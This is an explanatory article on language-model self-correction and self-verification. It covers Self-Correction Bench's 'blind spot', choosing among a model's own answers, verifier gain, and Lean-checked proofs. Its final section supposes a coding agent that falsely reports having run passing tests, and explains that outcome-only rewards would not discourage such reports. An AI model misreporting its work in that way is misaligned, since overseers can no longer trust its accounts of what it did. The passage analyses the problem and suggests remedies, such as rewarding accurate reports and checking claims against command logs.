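A model may recognize an error in someone else's text and still not correct it in its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing identical errors in the user's message and in the model's own reply. For example, the question "What is 1 + 1?" might be followed by "The answer is 3." The model explains that the answer is 2 when the error is in the user's message, but may stop without correcting it when the error is in its own reply.

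Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in own reply) / (share corrected in user's message)

A model that corrects 80% of the errors in a user's message but only 20% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some corrected slightly more of the errors in their own replies than in the user's message.

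Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. In its ordinary mode, Qwen3 14B reached the right answer 11.7% of the time after an error in its own reply. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it achieved in its reasoning mode. The model could evidently make the correction but usually didn't attempt it without the added word. Assistants rarely correct themselves in the examples used to train ordinary models, whereas such corrections are common in the training data for reasoning models. Training Llama 3.1 8B on just 5,306 examples of written reasoning reduced its blind spot by 76%.

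But every reply in this test contained an error, so the results don't show how many right answers "Wait" would turn into wrong ones. Inserted errors are also unusually easy to spot. When Tsui showed models their own natural errors in a user's message, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Models may therefore miss most natural errors because they can't recognize them, whether the errors appear in their own replies or in a user's message.

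### Choosing among a model's own answers

A model that answers a question several times might produce the right answer once but fail to identify it. Jain tested this in *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026) on 86 AIME problems, with eight attempts at each. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer on 54.7% of the problems but picked a right one on only 41.9%.

That is 47 problems against 36. Jain also reports that the model recovered 36% of the possible gain from having eight attempts, which implies that a single attempt would succeed on about 30 problems. The model's judgment therefore added about 6 problems out of a possible 17, which is much better than picking at random but far from perfect.

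Jain argues that this gap widens as models become more capable, but the test covered only two models. GPT-5.4-mini is also a small model, and OpenAI has since released much stronger ones. The score rose by 3.5 points when a stronger model from another company chose the answer and fell by 2.3 when a weaker one did. On 86 problems, these are differences of three and two problems, too few to establish a general rule.

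A much larger study supports the idea that a different model makes a better judge. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine kinds of task. They measured

verifier gain = (share of approved answers that are right) − (share of all answers that are right)

In the trivia test described earlier, Gemma gained about 6 points by this measure from judging its own answers. In the new study, models gained least from judging their own answers and most from judging those of unrelated models. The more the judge's own solutions resembled the ones it was judging, the more wrong answers it accepted.

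Reasoning training made models better at judging answers from other model families but reduced the gain from judging their own. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check adds little. They point out that Qwen3 models used phrases like "wait" or "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for older models. But these phrases are an unreliable sign of checking, and it seems at least as likely that a model that solves more problems is left mostly with errors it would judge correct.

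The study also found that checking helped more with math and logic puzzles such as sudoku than with factual questions. A model needs much the same knowledge to judge whether a date is right as to supply the date.

### Proofs checked by a program

Checking proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, avoids the problem of a checker that misses the same errors as the author. A proof in Lean spells out every step, and a program accepts it only if each step follows by fixed rules. Checking the steps doesn't require the ability to find the proof, and an invalid argument fails however persuasive it sounds.

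In July 2024, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaProof, which combines a language model with a search program, had solved in Lean three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. People had first translated the problems into Lean by hand. In 2025, the company Harmonic reported that its system Aristotle had solved five of that year's six problems, also in Lean. Rewriting a published human proof in Lean can expose gaps that its readers missed.

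The Olympiad results show that systems built on language models can produce long arguments with no invalid steps. That is hard to reconcile with the 2020 view that language models only imitate the sound of reasoning. But the checker guarantees that the steps are valid. When it rejects a step, the model gets an error signal that it wouldn't have if it were reviewing its own work, and it can try again. A finished proof therefore doesn't show how many of the failed attempts the model would have accepted without the checker.

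Lean also can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. If someone leaves out a condition when translating a theorem into Lean, a valid proof may establish the wrong result. Someone who understands the mathematics still has to read the statement, though this takes much less work than reading the whole proof.

### Reports on work that nobody checks

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. Software comes closest, because developers can run tests, but tests cover only the cases that someone thought of. For a legal summary or a market forecast, there may be no quick way to check the result.

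This matters more now that models often work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps and then report what they did. Suppose a coding agent writes "I ran all the tests and they passed" when it never ran any. The code may still be fine, but the report is false. A reward that depends only on the finished code would be the same whether the report was true or false, so it would not discourage the agent from writing what sounds like a careful engineer's report without checking anything.

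Shao and colleagues' model assessed its proofs more honestly once accurate assessments earned a reward, which suggests rewarding agents for accurate reports. When an agent claims to have run tests, developers could check the claim against a log of its commands. Honesty is harder to reward when an agent claims to have read a contract carefully and found no problems. A log can show that the agent opened the file, but a person or another model would have to reread the contract to determine whether the agent missed anything.
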